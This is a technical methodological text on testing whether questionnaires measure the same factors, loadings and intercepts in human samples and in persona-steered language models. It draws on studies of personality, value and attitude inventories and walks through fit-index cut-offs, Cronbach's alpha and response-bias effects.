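A low CFI is also common for long questionnaires with broad factors. Contreras wrote a questionnaire specifically for language models and found five factors that reappeared almost unchanged in a second set of runs. But the strict confirmatory model had a CFI of only .53.

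The exploratory results of Peereboom and colleagues are more convincing than the fit indices. When they let the data determine the factors, the items mostly grouped by trait in people's answers, but for both GPT models the first factor consisted almost entirely of reversed items. Average scores would not have shown this. GPT-4 runs with higher honesty-humility scores had lower dark-trait scores, as in people, and a researcher who looked only at those correlations might have concluded that the questionnaires were valid.

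These two studies are now mainly of historical interest. Their models date from 2023 and early 2024. One study used only 100 questionnaires per setting, and the other used no personas, so there was little to make its runs differ in personality. Such samples were very unlikely to show a human-style factor structure, whatever the models were capable of.

### Fitting both groups at once

If the factor model fits each group alone, the researcher can fit it to both at once, leaving the loadings and intercepts free to differ between groups. This configural model is the baseline for every later test. It adds no new restrictions, so its misfit is the sum of the misfit in the two groups, and good fit in a large group can hide poor fit in a small one.

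Suppose the baseline's excess misfit, χ²₀ − df₀, is 5,000 in the human sample and the factor model reduces it to 250, giving a CFI of .95. In a smaller sample from the steered language model, the factor model reduces it from 1,000 to 200, for a CFI of .80. Adding the two samples' figures gives 6,000 and 450, so the joint CFI is .925. That would pass the looser threshold of .90 that many researchers accept, even though the factor model fits the steered model's answers badly. The joint CFI can also hide poor fit in the human sample if the researcher counts thousands of repeated runs as separate respondents, because the language model's data then outweigh the human data.

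The configural model can fit well even when loadings differ greatly between groups. For example, an item may load at .80 in people and .10 in the steered model, so it is worth examining each group's loadings before the next test.

Newer language models do better at this level. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave four models information about real people and had them answer two Big Five questionnaires as those people. They analyzed the answers as networks of items, with clusters of strongly connected items serving as factors. On the first questionnaire, Gemma 4 31B reproduced the expected five clusters in every prompt condition. The network for gpt-oss-120b matched the human one in four conditions, DeepSeek V4-Flash's in three and Qwen 3.5 Plus's in one. Most other comparisons showed a partial match.

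On the second questionnaire, people's answers did not form five clean clusters, and no language model fully matched the human structure. Even so, the early conclusion that language models cannot reproduce a human factor structure is out of date, at least for personality. But none of the comparisons on the first questionnaire showed equal loadings.

Gemma 4 31B also passed when the prompt contained only demographic information, although it predicted individual answers less well than when the prompt included relevant personal details. A language model can thus produce the right clusters even when given little information about how the respondents differ in personality.

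### Comparing the pattern of loadings

Some researchers let every item load on every factor in each group and then measure how similar the resulting factors are. The usual measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σλ_j λ′_j / √(Σλ_j² × Σλ′_j²)

The sums run over the items, where λ_j is the loading in one group and λ′_j is the loading in the other. A value of 1 means the two sets of loadings are proportional. If every loading in the steered model were half the human loading, φ would still be 1, so a high value cannot replace a test of equal loadings.

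Congruence can also be high just because all the loadings are positive. Suppose six items have loadings of .8, .8, .8, .3, .3 and .3 in people and .3, .3, .3, .8, .8 and .8 in a language model. The strongest items in people are the weakest in the model, yet φ is still .66. Searching for the best match between several factors raises φ further.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė corrected for this with a permutation test. They extracted three factors from the language models' answers to each of four work questionnaires and matched them to the human factors. Then they shuffled the item labels in the models' loadings 500 times and repeated the matching each time. A genuine match should be closer than nearly all the shuffled ones.

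| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average after shuffling | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | .83 | .37 | 30 of 37 (the other 7 had no valid solution) |
| Work engagement | .86 | .76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | .77 | .73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | .80 | .71 | 20 of 37 |

Work engagement had the highest congruence, but for ten of the language models it was no higher than with shuffled labels. Work performance had slightly lower congruence but much stronger evidence of a real match. One general factor dominates people's scores on the three questionnaires with high chance levels. That probably explains the difference, because swapping labels between items with similar loadings has little effect on congruence. A moral questionnaire on which most items rise and fall together would need the same correction for chance.

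The subscales were also less distinct in the language models' answers than in people's. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the correlations between items from different subscales with those between items in the same subscale, and treated a ratio above .85 as a sign that two subscales are not distinct. A third of subscale pairs exceeded this limit in people's answers, compared with an average of 67 per cent in the language models' answers.

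On the performance and engagement scales, the typical language model's answers to an item also varied less across respondents, with a standard deviation about half the human figure. The researchers suggest that this narrow range helps to inflate the correlations. It can do so only if the part of each answer that is specific to one item shrinks more than the part the items share, which seems to have happened here. Shrinking all answers towards the middle by the same proportion would leave the correlations unchanged.

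All 68 items appeared in a single conversation, so some of the overlap may come from the language models keeping their answers consistent with earlier ones. Still, the models tested were recent, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the questionnaires were standard. The results suggest that recent models often get the broad grouping of items right but exaggerate how closely the groups are related.

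### Why consistent answers can have the wrong structure

Cronbach's alpha depends only on the number of items, k, and their average correlation, r̄, if the items have equal variances:

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

The formula for alpha doesn't take into account why the items correlate. In the study by Sühr and colleagues, Llama 2 had an average alpha of .94, higher than the human .87, even though a one-factor model had a CFI of only .49 on the same scales.

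Response bias can produce this result. As in Meyer and colleagues' model, let σ_θ² be the trait variance and σ_b² the bias variance. After the usual rescoring of reversed items, two items that point the same way have a covariance of σ_θ² + σ_b², and two that point in opposite directions have a covariance of σ_θ² − σ_b². If every item points the same way, trait and bias are therefore indistinguishable. If half the k items are reversed, the average covariance is σ_θ² − σ_b²/(k − 1), so bias lowers the average instead of raising it.

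Take a six-item scale with an error variance of 1:

| Main source of variation | σ_θ² | σ_b² | Alpha, no reversed items | Alpha, half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.9 | 0.1 | .86 | .83 |
| Response bias | 0.1 | 0.9 | .86 | −.30 |

Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Across 29 personality and risk measures, the larger the share of reversed items, the less consistent the language models appeared (a correlation of −.95, compared with −.41 in people). On measures with few or no reversed items, alpha ranged from .85 to .96. On balanced measures, the average correlation between items was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −.52. Proprietary models showed less response bias than open-weight ones, but they still showed some.

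These figures describe differences between 56 language models without personas, and a steered sample from a single model may behave differently. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 31 models that answered as a range of employees. In every model, personas that agreed more with ordinary items tended to disagree more with reversed items, as they should. Personas seem to create enough real differences in what the answers express to outweigh the bias. A researcher can check this for a steered model by adding a few reversed items to the questionnaire.

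Reversed items do not protect against social desirability bias. A language model biased toward socially desirable answers will agree with "I keep my promises" and disagree with "I cheat when I can", just as an honest respondent would. The bias shows up in the correlations between scales, because scores on desirable traits rise and fall together.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) may have observed this in *Personality Without Persons?*, when they gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 language models from 49 families. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least .92. Comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning also suggested that alignment training shifts scores towards desirable traits. But differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in scores, so this sample was poorly suited to revealing five separate dimensions.

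Plisiecki and colleagues found a shared component across 45 questionnaires, some of them about values, that supports the same conclusion. This component had an absolute correlation of .91 with the models' scores on a questionnaire designed to detect socially desirable answers. Each questionnaire could look consistent on its own even though many of them measured much the same thing.

Even in a well-designed persona sample, a high alpha doesn't mean that trait scores predict behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), 11 language models with personas had average alphas between .79 and .86 on the Big Five, about the same as people's, but their trait scores correlated at only about .06 with the behaviour the traits should predict.

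### Attitudes that are too closely related

Political and social attitudes are closer to values than personality traits are, and studies of them have found the same excess of coherence. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) gave 28 language models demographic personas and compared their answers to 52 attitude questions with those in the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans. The personas' attitudes were substantially more correlated than the public's. The main dimension of disagreement was too strong, and smaller dimensions that exist among people were missing. Controlling for demographic traits reduced the correlations much more in the models than in people, so a large part of the excess came from how the models inferred attitudes from demographics.

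*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that the problem persists in some of the newest models. Answers to unrelated questions, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in personas as in people. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in personas' answers as in people's. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, was the most extreme. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, while the two open-weight models answered them separately, so the format may explain part of the gap.

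They also found that higher temperatures, longer backstories and instructions to be diverse brought the correlations closer to human levels, but mostly by making answers more random. With these changes, the simulated retest reliability of the personas on one model, Qwen3.8-27B, was only 33 to 59 per cent of the human level. A steered sample could therefore pass a factor test because random noise weakened correlations that would otherwise be much too strong. Comparing its correlations with people's at the human level of reliability would reveal this.

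Bang and colleagues had more success with personas that differed from one another in stable ways, including randomly assigned priorities among six Schwartz values. Of the methods compared at the same reliability, these personas came closest to the human correlations, though they still differed from them more than two human samples differed from each other. The approach suits survey simulation better than measurement, because if the researcher assigns values independently, the factor structure in the answers partly reflects that decision.

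### How far this carries over to values

Most of the evidence concerns personality and work scales, and some of it probably transfers to values better than the rest. Misleading consistency should be at least as great a danger for values. The Schwartz portraits all describe someone who holds the value in question, and the scored items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire all point the same way too, so neither inventory can separate a trait from a general preference for high answers. Most of the values they describe are also socially desirable. Subtracting each respondent's average answer, as many Schwartz researchers do, removes a uniform response bias, but it also changes the correlations between items, so the human data need the same treatment.

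The excessive coherence of the personas' attitudes is also likely to affect the factor structure. If a persona's politics determines nearly all its answers, the five moral foundations could merge into one or two factors. Using value profiles that vary each foundation separately should reduce this risk, but the separation between the factors would then come partly from the prompt.

The failure to find any human structure seems less likely to carry over, because the structure of values is already visible in language. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) represented the 57 items of the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Without any respondents, the similarities between these embeddings recovered the value dimensions about as well as human data did.

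Schwartz's theory also arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) examined a language model's activations when it expressed values by default and when it was prompted to express them. The directions common to both cases, one for each of the ten Schwartz values, formed groups consistent with this circle, but the directions that distinguished prompted from default values did not.

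A steered model might therefore reproduce the human factors on a value inventory simply because items about the same value use similar words. Passing the configural test would be weaker evidence for the model than for people, whose answers also depend on their own priorities. A researcher could check this by predicting the correlations between items from the similarity of their texts, then removing that prediction from both the human and the model correlations. If the remaining correlations still match, the shared structure involves more than wording.

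## Testing whether loadings and intercepts are equal

When the same items belong to the same factors in people and in a steered language model, researchers can test whether those items also have equal loadings and intercepts. They start from the configural model, require one more set of parameters to be equal at each step, and look at how much the fit worsens. Each new model is nested in the previous one, meaning that it is a special case of it, so the added constraints never reduce the total misfit. Researchers have to decide how large an increase is acceptable.

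### Giving the factor a unit and a zero point

A factor such as concern for fairness has no natural unit or zero point. If every respondent's factor level doubled and every loading halved, the expected answers would not change. They would also stay the same if everyone's factor level shifted by the same amount and the intercepts changed to offset it. The researcher therefore has to choose a unit and a zero point before software can estimate the loadings and intercepts.

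One common solution is to pick a reference item. Cheung (2025), in *Measurement Equivalence/Invariance*, fixes that item's loading at 1 and its intercept at 0 in every group, so the factor takes on the item's units. This assumes that the item's loading and intercept are in fact equal across groups. A course example by Newsom (2025) instead makes the loadings of five items add up to five in each group, so no single item sets the unit.

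Comparisons with people are easiest to interpret if the human sample is the reference group, with factor means fixed at 0 and variances at 1. A factor mean of 0.5 in the steered sample would then be half a human standard deviation above the human average. *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026) uses this scaling with boys as the reference group and estimates the girls' factor means and variances relative to theirs.

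### What each step constrains

The six fairness items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, for example, give 6 variances, 15 covariances and 6 means in each group, or 54 observed statistics across the two groups. With one factor, the configural model estimates 6 loadings, 6 intercepts and 6 residual variances per group, or 36 parameters in total, which leaves 18 degrees of freedom.

| Model | Newly equal in both groups | Newly free in the steered sample | Degrees of freedom |
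|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Nothing | Nothing | 18 |
| Metric | 6 loadings | Factor variance | 23 |
| Scalar | 6 intercepts | Factor mean | 28 |
| Residual | 6 residual variances | Nothing | 34 |

In the configural model, the factor has a variance of 1 and a mean of 0 in both groups, because nothing links their scales yet. Setting the loadings equal gives the groups a common unit, so the software can estimate the factor's variance in the steered sample. Setting the intercepts equal as well gives them a common zero point, so it can also estimate the steered sample's mean. If the scalar model is acceptable, fixing that mean at 0 adds one degree of freedom, and the loss of fit tests whether the groups differ in their average level of the value.

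With two groups, the metric and scalar steps each add degrees of freedom equal to the number of items minus the number of factors. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) compared people with GPT-4o-mini on a questionnaire with 15 items and four factors. The degrees of freedom rose by 11 at each step, from 168 to 179 and then 190, and the residual step added 15. For all 30 scored items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and its five factors, the degrees of freedom would be 790, 815 and 840.

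The 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire has ten factors, so each step adds 11 degrees of freedom, with only one for each value that has two items. For these values, a poor result would show that the difference between the groups is not the same on both items, but not which item is responsible.

A common mistake is to leave the factor variance at 1 in both groups while requiring equal loadings. Suppose two items load at 0.8 in both groups, but the factor variance is 1 in people and 0.25 in the steered sample. The covariance between the items is then 0.64 in people and 0.16 in the steered sample. With both variances fixed at 1, the steered loadings appear to be 0.4, and the test wrongly rejects equal loadings. This mistake can also be caught by counting degrees of freedom, because the metric step in the fairness example would add six instead of five.

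### How unequal parameters distort a comparison of means

Write H for people, M for the steered language model and κ (kappa) for a group's factor mean. The gap between the groups' average answers to item *j* is then

x̄_j(M) − x̄_j(H) = τ_j(M) − τ_j(H) + λ_j(M) κ(M) − λ_j(H) κ(H)

If the loadings and intercepts are equal, item j's gap reduces to λ_j [κ(M) − κ(H)]. Dividing each item's gap by its loading should then give the same value for every item. Cheung describes scalar invariance as all items implying the same difference between the groups.

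Suppose the factor means are equal, but something makes the language model answer the first of three items almost a point too high.

| Item | Loading in both groups | Human intercept | Steered intercept | Gap in average answers | Gap divided by loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

With both factor means at zero, people average 4.20 over the three items and the steered model averages 4.50. The value has not changed, but the gap of 0.30 looks like a successful steering effect. In a scalar model, a single difference in factor means has to explain all three item gaps. With the items weighted equally, the best-fitting difference is 0.37, which predicts gaps of 0.30, 0.26 and 0.33. The actual gaps are 0.90, 0 and 0, which are so far from these predictions that a test on a reasonably large sample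 would reject the scalar model.

Suppose instead that the intercepts are equal, the human factor mean is 0 and the steered model's is 1, but all the model's loadings are half the human ones: 0.40, 0.35 and 0.45. The gap on each item then equals the model's loading, and the average gap is 0.40. With the human loadings it would have been 0.80, so steering looks half as strong as it is.

An invariance test would not catch this second problem. Dividing each gap by the human loading gives 0.5 for all three items. The data are the same as those from a steered sample with human loadings, a quarter of the human factor variance and a factor mean of 0.5. Both the metric and the scalar model would fit, and the researcher would report an effect of half a unit.

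The test detects a change in the loadings only if they change unevenly. If only the first loading halves, the gaps are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. The first item also covaries less with the other two than its human loading implies, so the metric model fits worse.

To detect a uniform reduction, researchers need outside information about how much the value varies in the steered sample. They can, for example, assign the language model the value profiles of the human sample, so that the assigned levels vary as much as people's own. An estimated factor variance a quarter of the human one would then suggest that the model responds weakly to the assigned values.

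### The chi-square difference test

The oldest way to judge the loss of fit is to subtract one model's χ² from the next:

Δχ² = χ²(constrained) − χ²(unconstrained)

If the new constraints are true, this difference follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the constraints add, so its average equals that number. With five added degrees of freedom, a difference above 11.07 is significant at the 5 per cent level. Robust estimators correct χ² for answers that are not normally distributed, and the difference between two corrected values needs a special formula. In an example in Cheung's slides, subtracting the corrected values gives 144.3, while the proper formula gives 140.1.

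The test is very sensitive to sample size. In the comparison of 4,649 boys and 4,842 girls, requiring equal intercepts raised χ² by 146.0 with four added degrees of freedom, far above the threshold of 9.49, but lowered the CFI by only .0042. Although the intercepts were not exactly equal, this constraint hardly worsened the fit.

A small study can easily miss unequal intercepts. The difference in χ² of 146 is about 142 more than chance alone would produce on average, and this excess is proportional to the sample size. With 300 children in total, the excess would average about 4.5, and the expected difference in χ² would be 8.5. That is below the threshold, so a study of this size would miss the same unequal intercepts more often than not.

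### Cut-offs for changes in fit indices

Because of this sensitivity, most researchers now look at how much the fit indices change. Cheung and Rensvold (2002) examined 20 indices using simulated pairs of groups. They recommended three, including the change in CFI, because these depended on neither sample size nor model complexity. By their rule, a fall in CFI of more than .01 counts against invariance. *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (Chen, 2007) reports two further simulation studies and adds limits for two other indices.

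| Step | Largest acceptable fall in CFI | Largest acceptable rise in RMSEA | Largest acceptable rise in SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loadings | .010 | .015 | .030 |
| Equal intercepts | .010 | .015 | .010 |

According to Zercher and colleagues, these limits apply to samples of more than 300. The SRMR has a looser limit for loadings because Chen found it more sensitive to unequal loadings than to unequal intercepts.

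Researchers combine the limits in different ways, which can change the conclusion. Cheung's slides include an analysis of three work-related scales in seven European regions, with 400 simulated respondents per region. Constraining the intercepts to be equal lowered the CFI by .028, but raised the RMSEA by only .009 and the SRMR by .006. A researcher who uses only the CFI limit would reject scalar invariance. But Chen recommends that the CFI be "supplemented" by one of the other indices, and a researcher who requires two indices to exceed their limits would accept scalar invariance. Researchers should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results. For a claim about means, the cautious choice is to reject scalar invariance even if only the CFI exceeds its limit.

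Some methodologists consider a limit of .01 too lenient. Meade, Johnson and Braddy found in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* that a limit of .002 performed well on simulated data known not to be invariant. By that standard, the boys' and girls' intercepts were not equal.

Hayduk (2016) argues in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* that researchers rarely test the configural model properly before adding constraints. If that model is wrong, a small change in fit only shows that two wrong models are about equally bad. This matters for language models because their factor structure is often the weakest part of the comparison. But requiring the configural model to have a non-significant χ² would also disqualify most long questionnaires answered by people, so it is more practical to look for large unexplained correlations between particular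 items in each group.

### Why the cut-offs may not suit language models

Changes in fit indices have no known sampling distribution, as *Inequality in socio-emotional skills* points out, so the limits on these changes are rules of thumb from simulations. The limits are reliable only for data like the simulated data, and steered samples can differ from that data in several ways.

One difference is how strongly the items correlate. From the formula for the CFI, the fall caused by new constraints is

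(Δχ² − Δdf) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

where the subscript 0 marks the baseline model. Stronger correlations increase the baseline misfit, so the same loss of fit causes a smaller fall in CFI. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found a median average correlation between items of .36 in language models, compared with .22 in 263 people. For six items that all correlate equally, the baseline misfit per respondent is 2.4 times as large at .36 as at .22. If one of two equal groups has the higher correlation, a loss of fit that would lower the CFI by .010 between two human groups lowers it by only about .006. The calculation assumes that Δχ² stays the same, although a steered sample with less random variation might also raise it.

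Chen found that when all the affected items differ in the same direction, fit does not always change more as the share of affected items grows. The loading example above suggests why. When every loading falls by half, the factor variance absorbs the whole difference. Biases in language models may often take this form, because a general response habit affects most items at once.

It is better to derive limits for the study at hand. The researcher simulates data with the observed loadings, correlations and sample sizes, once with parameters equal across groups and once with a difference large enough to matter, and checks which changes in CFI distinguish the two cases.

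### Large steered samples and small human ones

A researcher can generate as many completed questionnaires as the budget allows, but the human sample still limits precision. For an unequal intercept, the excess in χ² is proportional to

n_H n_M / (n_H + n_M)

where n_H and n_M are the two sample sizes. With 500 people and 500 steered respondents this is 250. With 5,000 steered respondents it is 455, and with infinitely many it is 500. The extra data can at most double the excess.

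A larger steered sample has the opposite effect on the CFI, because the baseline misfit keeps growing with the total sample. The fall in CFI is roughly proportional to n_H n_M / (n_H + n_M)², which drops by two thirds when the steered sample grows from 500 to 5,000. Unequal intercepts that lowered the CFI by .012 would then lower it by only .004 and stay within the usual limit. In Chen's simulations, changes were also smaller when the groups were unequal in size. Researchers can avoid this by repeating the test on random subsets of the steered sample that are as large as the human sample.

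Counting repeated runs as separate respondents can make the test reject equality far too often. Suppose the steered sample has 50 profiles with 100 runs each, and 80 per cent of the variance specific to each item lies between profiles. The 5,000 questionnaires then hold about as much information as 62 independent ones. If this sample were compared with 500 people on six items whose intercepts are exactly equal, the χ² difference would average about 41 instead of 5. Averaging the runs into one row per profile, or using standard errors that allow for clustering, avoids the problem.

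In a small sample, by contrast, a non-significant result is only weak evidence that loadings or intercepts are equal. With 100 people, 100 independent steered respondents and residuals with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the groups' averages on one item has a margin of error of about 0.28 points, even if the factor levels are known exactly. The test would usually miss an intercept difference of 0.25 points, though many studies would count a difference of that size as a steering effect.

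Changes in fit indices do not solve this problem. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* reviews simulations with ordered answer categories in which, at a sample size of 300, the CFI and the RMSEA each missed some cases where 30 per cent of the items differed by a large amount.

To support a claim of equality, a researcher needs to state in advance how large a difference would be harmless, then show that the confidence interval for the difference lies within that range. Cheung's software calculates such intervals for loadings and intercepts. If the claimed steering effect is 0.3 points, an interval from −0.4 to 0.4 for an intercept difference doesn't support equality, even though it includes zero, because it also includes differences as large as the effect.

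### Continuous or ordinal answers

Value inventories usually offer five or six answer options. Many researchers treat the answers as continuous numbers and use a robust form of maximum likelihood, as Cipriani and colleagues did. An ordinal factor model instead assumes that each answer reflects an underlying continuous reaction to the item, which thresholds divide into the available options. Its usual estimator, WLSMV, starts from polychoric correlations, which estimate how strongly the underlying reactions to two items correlate.

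The underlying reactions have no fixed unit, so stronger reactions with thresholds spaced further apart would produce the same answers. *Assessing evidence of measurement invariance of the Mental Health Inventory (MHI-5)* therefore tests equal thresholds before equal loadings, reversing the usual emphasis. *Ordinal measurement invariance of three retained GAEU-1 dimensions* uses the same order and tests equal intercepts last. *Assessing mathematics anxiety with the AMAS* skips the separate test of loadings and goes straight from the configural to the scalar model.

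Setting the five thresholds of a six-option item equal across the samples adds five constraints but lets the steered sample's underlying reaction have its own mean and variance, so the step adds three degrees of freedom per item. An item with three options has only two thresholds, so the step adds no degrees of freedom and their equality can't be tested.

*Self-development inquiry (SDi) scale* dealt with empty categories by merging the two lowest options in both groups. Merging more options can leave too few categories to test thresholds separately. If a model steered towards fairness never answers 1, 2 or 3, for example, the researcher would have to merge options 1 to 4, which would leave only three categories.

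The choice of method matters most when answers crowd towards one end of the scale. For example, a six-point item might have thresholds at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a reaction with a loading of 1 and a residual standard deviation of 1. The expected answer then rises by about 0.99 points per unit of the factor when it is 3.5, by 0.70 when it is 5.3, and by 0.30 when it is 5.8. A continuous analysis would therefore give a smaller loading for a group near the top of the scale than for one near the middle, even though the item works the same way in both. An ordinal analysis could show that the underlying loadings are equal.

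Continuous estimation seems adequate for six-point answers that cover most of the scale, but the ordinal method is safer for a steered model whose average answers are above 5. Running both, as the SDi study did, shows whether a failed test might be due to answers bunching near the top of the scale. The usual CFI cutoffs also call for more caution with ordinal data. The simulations reviewed in *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* support them mainly when the sample is at least 1,000, the model is correctly specified and the researcher can accept slight differences.

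The metric and scalar models leave the factor and residual variances free, so unequal variances do not by themselves violate invariance. But they are common in these comparisons. Cipriani and colleagues found that the variance of every subscale differed between people and GPT-4o-mini. Their method may have contributed, because they averaged each simulated respondent's answers over three prompts.

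### Why intercepts might differ

A habit of agreeing is an obvious candidate, but the evidence for it in language models is mixed. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models to classify legal texts. The questions offered either a neutral choice between two labels or a yes-or-no answer. In English, the models chose the second label 31 to 203 per cent more often when choosing it meant answering "no". Four of the five models also said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed with a classification, where "no" means agreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

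The results suggest that a preference for particular answer words can depend on the language and the question format, although these models date from 2024 and early 2025 and classifying legal texts is not much like rating values. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a bias limited to agree-or-disagree questions would shift the intercepts of half the items for each foundation, which a scalar test could detect. The Schwartz portraits all use the same format, so a bias there would affect every item, and the factor mean could absorb much of it.

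If half the items are reversed, the scalar test would reveal a preference for high numbers. A model that always answers 4 on a five-point scale scores 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reversed items after rescoring, so its scores differ from people's in opposite directions on the two kinds of item. Its average of 3 would hide the bias, because human averages are often close to the midpoint, as Sühr and colleagues note.

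Language models may also give answers that people would approve of. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models 50 personas with known levels of the Big Five traits. The models answered as each persona twice, once honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instructions to impress caused large shifts in the estimated trait scores towards desirable traits, although the assigned personality was the same. Such a bias can therefore easily be mistaken for a change in the trait.

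Those shifts followed an explicit instruction, so they do not show how strong the bias is in a normal run. Okada and colleagues reduced them by having the models choose between two equally desirable statements. Comparing the models with people in this way would require human answers in the same format. For existing questionnaires, researchers could have raters score how desirable each item is, then check whether the language model's intercepts exceed people's by the largest margin on the most desirable items.

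### Why loadings might differ

People distinguish between items on the same topic. Someone who cares about fairness may strongly endorse equal treatment before the law but be lukewarm about equal incomes, so the item on incomes has a lower loading. If a steered language model responds only to the items' shared topic, it may answer both alike. Loadings of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 for three fairness items in people might become 0.6 for all three in the model. The average loading would hardly change, but a metric invariance test with enough data would reject equal loadings across the two groups.

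*Probable but Not Valid* offers indirect evidence for this kind of flattening. In 42 of 47 comparisons, the average correlation between items was higher in the language model's answers than in those of the same 100 people. The median was .36 for the model and .22 for the people, which would correspond to standardised loadings of .60 and .47 if a single factor with equal loadings explained all the correlations. Smaller residuals could also raise standardised loadings without violating metric invariance, so testing for invariance requires comparing the unstandardised loadings.

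Steering can also reduce the variation in some answers more than others. When Plisiecki and colleagues asked 50 models to answer as a typical human, the variance of a typical item fell by about 61 per cent compared with a neutral prompt. The reduction differed between items, and these differences were fairly stable across random halves of the models. They were also related to changes in the items' loadings, even after allowing for a uniform reduction. These loadings describe differences between models, so the effect may not be the same within one steered model. If the effect is the same, a persona prompt could itself make the loadings unequal, and passing the test under a neutral prompt would not show that the steered model would pass it.

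## What complete tests between people and simulated respondents found

Only one project appears to have tested human and language-model answers at all four levels of invariance. Cipriani and colleagues ran four preregistered studies, each comparing about 300 people in the UK with a similar number of respondents simulated by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024. They gave the model demographic personas with an age, a gender and, in three of the studies, an ethnicity, but did not steer it towards a level of any trait. None of their questionnaires measured values. The studies are still the best available guide to what happens when researchers apply the full sequence of tests to a language model.

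### Four studies with demographic personas

The researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini to impersonate a person with the stated characteristics and answer the whole questionnaire in one reply. Every simulated respondent answered under three differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the three answers to each item. They accepted a level of invariance only if the changes in CFI and RMSEA both stayed within Chen's limits (.010 and .015).

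Studies 1 and 2 used existing questionnaires, one about how much people notice everyday signs of climate change, such as droughts, and the other about how competent they feel with information technology. For Studies 3 and 4, the researchers built new questionnaires from GPT-4o-mini's answers. Experts screened a set of draft items, the model answered those that remained, and the researchers used an exploratory factor analysis of its answers to decide which items to keep and how to group them. People answered the items only after this selection.

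The table gives the CFI at each level, with the change from the previous level in brackets.

| Study | Questionnaire | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Climate change awareness, 15 items | .894 | .853 (−.041) | .762 (−.091) | .000 (−.762) |
| 2 | Competence with technology, 25 items | .953 | .937 (−.016) | .906 (−.031) | .819 (−.087) |
| 3 | Shame and guilt about using AI, 9 items | .980 | .972 (−.008) | .961 (−.011) | .000 (−.961) |
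| 4 | Anxiety about AI, 13 items | .962 | .956 (−.006) | .949 (−.007) | .390 (−.559) |

These figures show that configural invariance held in three studies and metric invariance in two, which does not support the abstract's description of both as consistent across the studies. Cipriani and colleagues rejected every level in Study 1. In Study 2 they report "partial support" for metric invariance, because the CFI fell by more than its limit while the RMSEA rose by only .012. Their rule required both indices to stay within their limits, so the metric model failed.

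The abstract also reports full invariance between simulated men and women, which is true only of Studies 3 and 4. Requiring equal intercepts for the two genders lowered the CFI to .640 in Study 1 and from .953 to .932 in Study 2. So on the existing questionnaires, a persona's gender changed the answers to some items more than a difference in the underlying factor could explain. Before comparing a whole steered sample with people, researchers should check for such differences between its personas.

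### Similar averages without a shared structure

In Study 1, even the configural model did not fit acceptably, so there was no common set of factors on which to compare people and simulated respondents. Yet the two groups' typical scores did not differ significantly on any of the four subscales (*p* values from .09 to .89). A researcher who compared only these scores might have missed the problem and concluded that GPT-4o-mini's personas were about as aware of climate change as the British public.

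The joint CFI of .894 overstates the fit for the simulated data, which had a CFI of .827 on their own. Working back from the published chi-square values gives roughly .93 for the people, so the questionnaire worked tolerably well in the group it was written for. The variances and the shapes of the score distributions also differed between the two groups on every subscale.

Cipriani and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure, including the five-point answer scale and online disinformation about climate change in the model's training data. A simpler explanation is that age, gender and ethnicity are weak predictors of whether someone notices droughts. The fit statistics are consistent with this. The baseline model's misfit was only about half as large in the simulated data as in the human data, so the simulated answers to different items were much less correlated.

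Age is probably more informative about how competent someone feels with technology, and in Study 2 the simulated answers were more strongly related than people's. That study also matched each simulated respondent to a real person of the same age and gender. Within these pairs, scores on corresponding subscales correlated at .20 to .34, but scores on different subscales correlated about as strongly. For example, the simulated score for general competence correlated at .27 with people's general competence and at .35 with their confidence in solving problems. The simulated answers seem to reflect a broad effect of age and gender rather than differences specific to each subscale.

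In Study 2, people and simulated respondents fit the same factor structure, with a configural CFI of .953, but their intercepts clearly differed. The human data had been public since 2021 and might have been in GPT-4o-mini's training data, which may have helped the result in a way that would not apply to a new questionnaire.

### How strong the favourable results are

Studies 3 and 4 provide the only evidence of scalar invariance here, and memorised data cannot explain their results. GPT-4o-mini's training data ends in October 2023, before the new questionnaires existed, and the researchers collected the human answers in February and March 2025.

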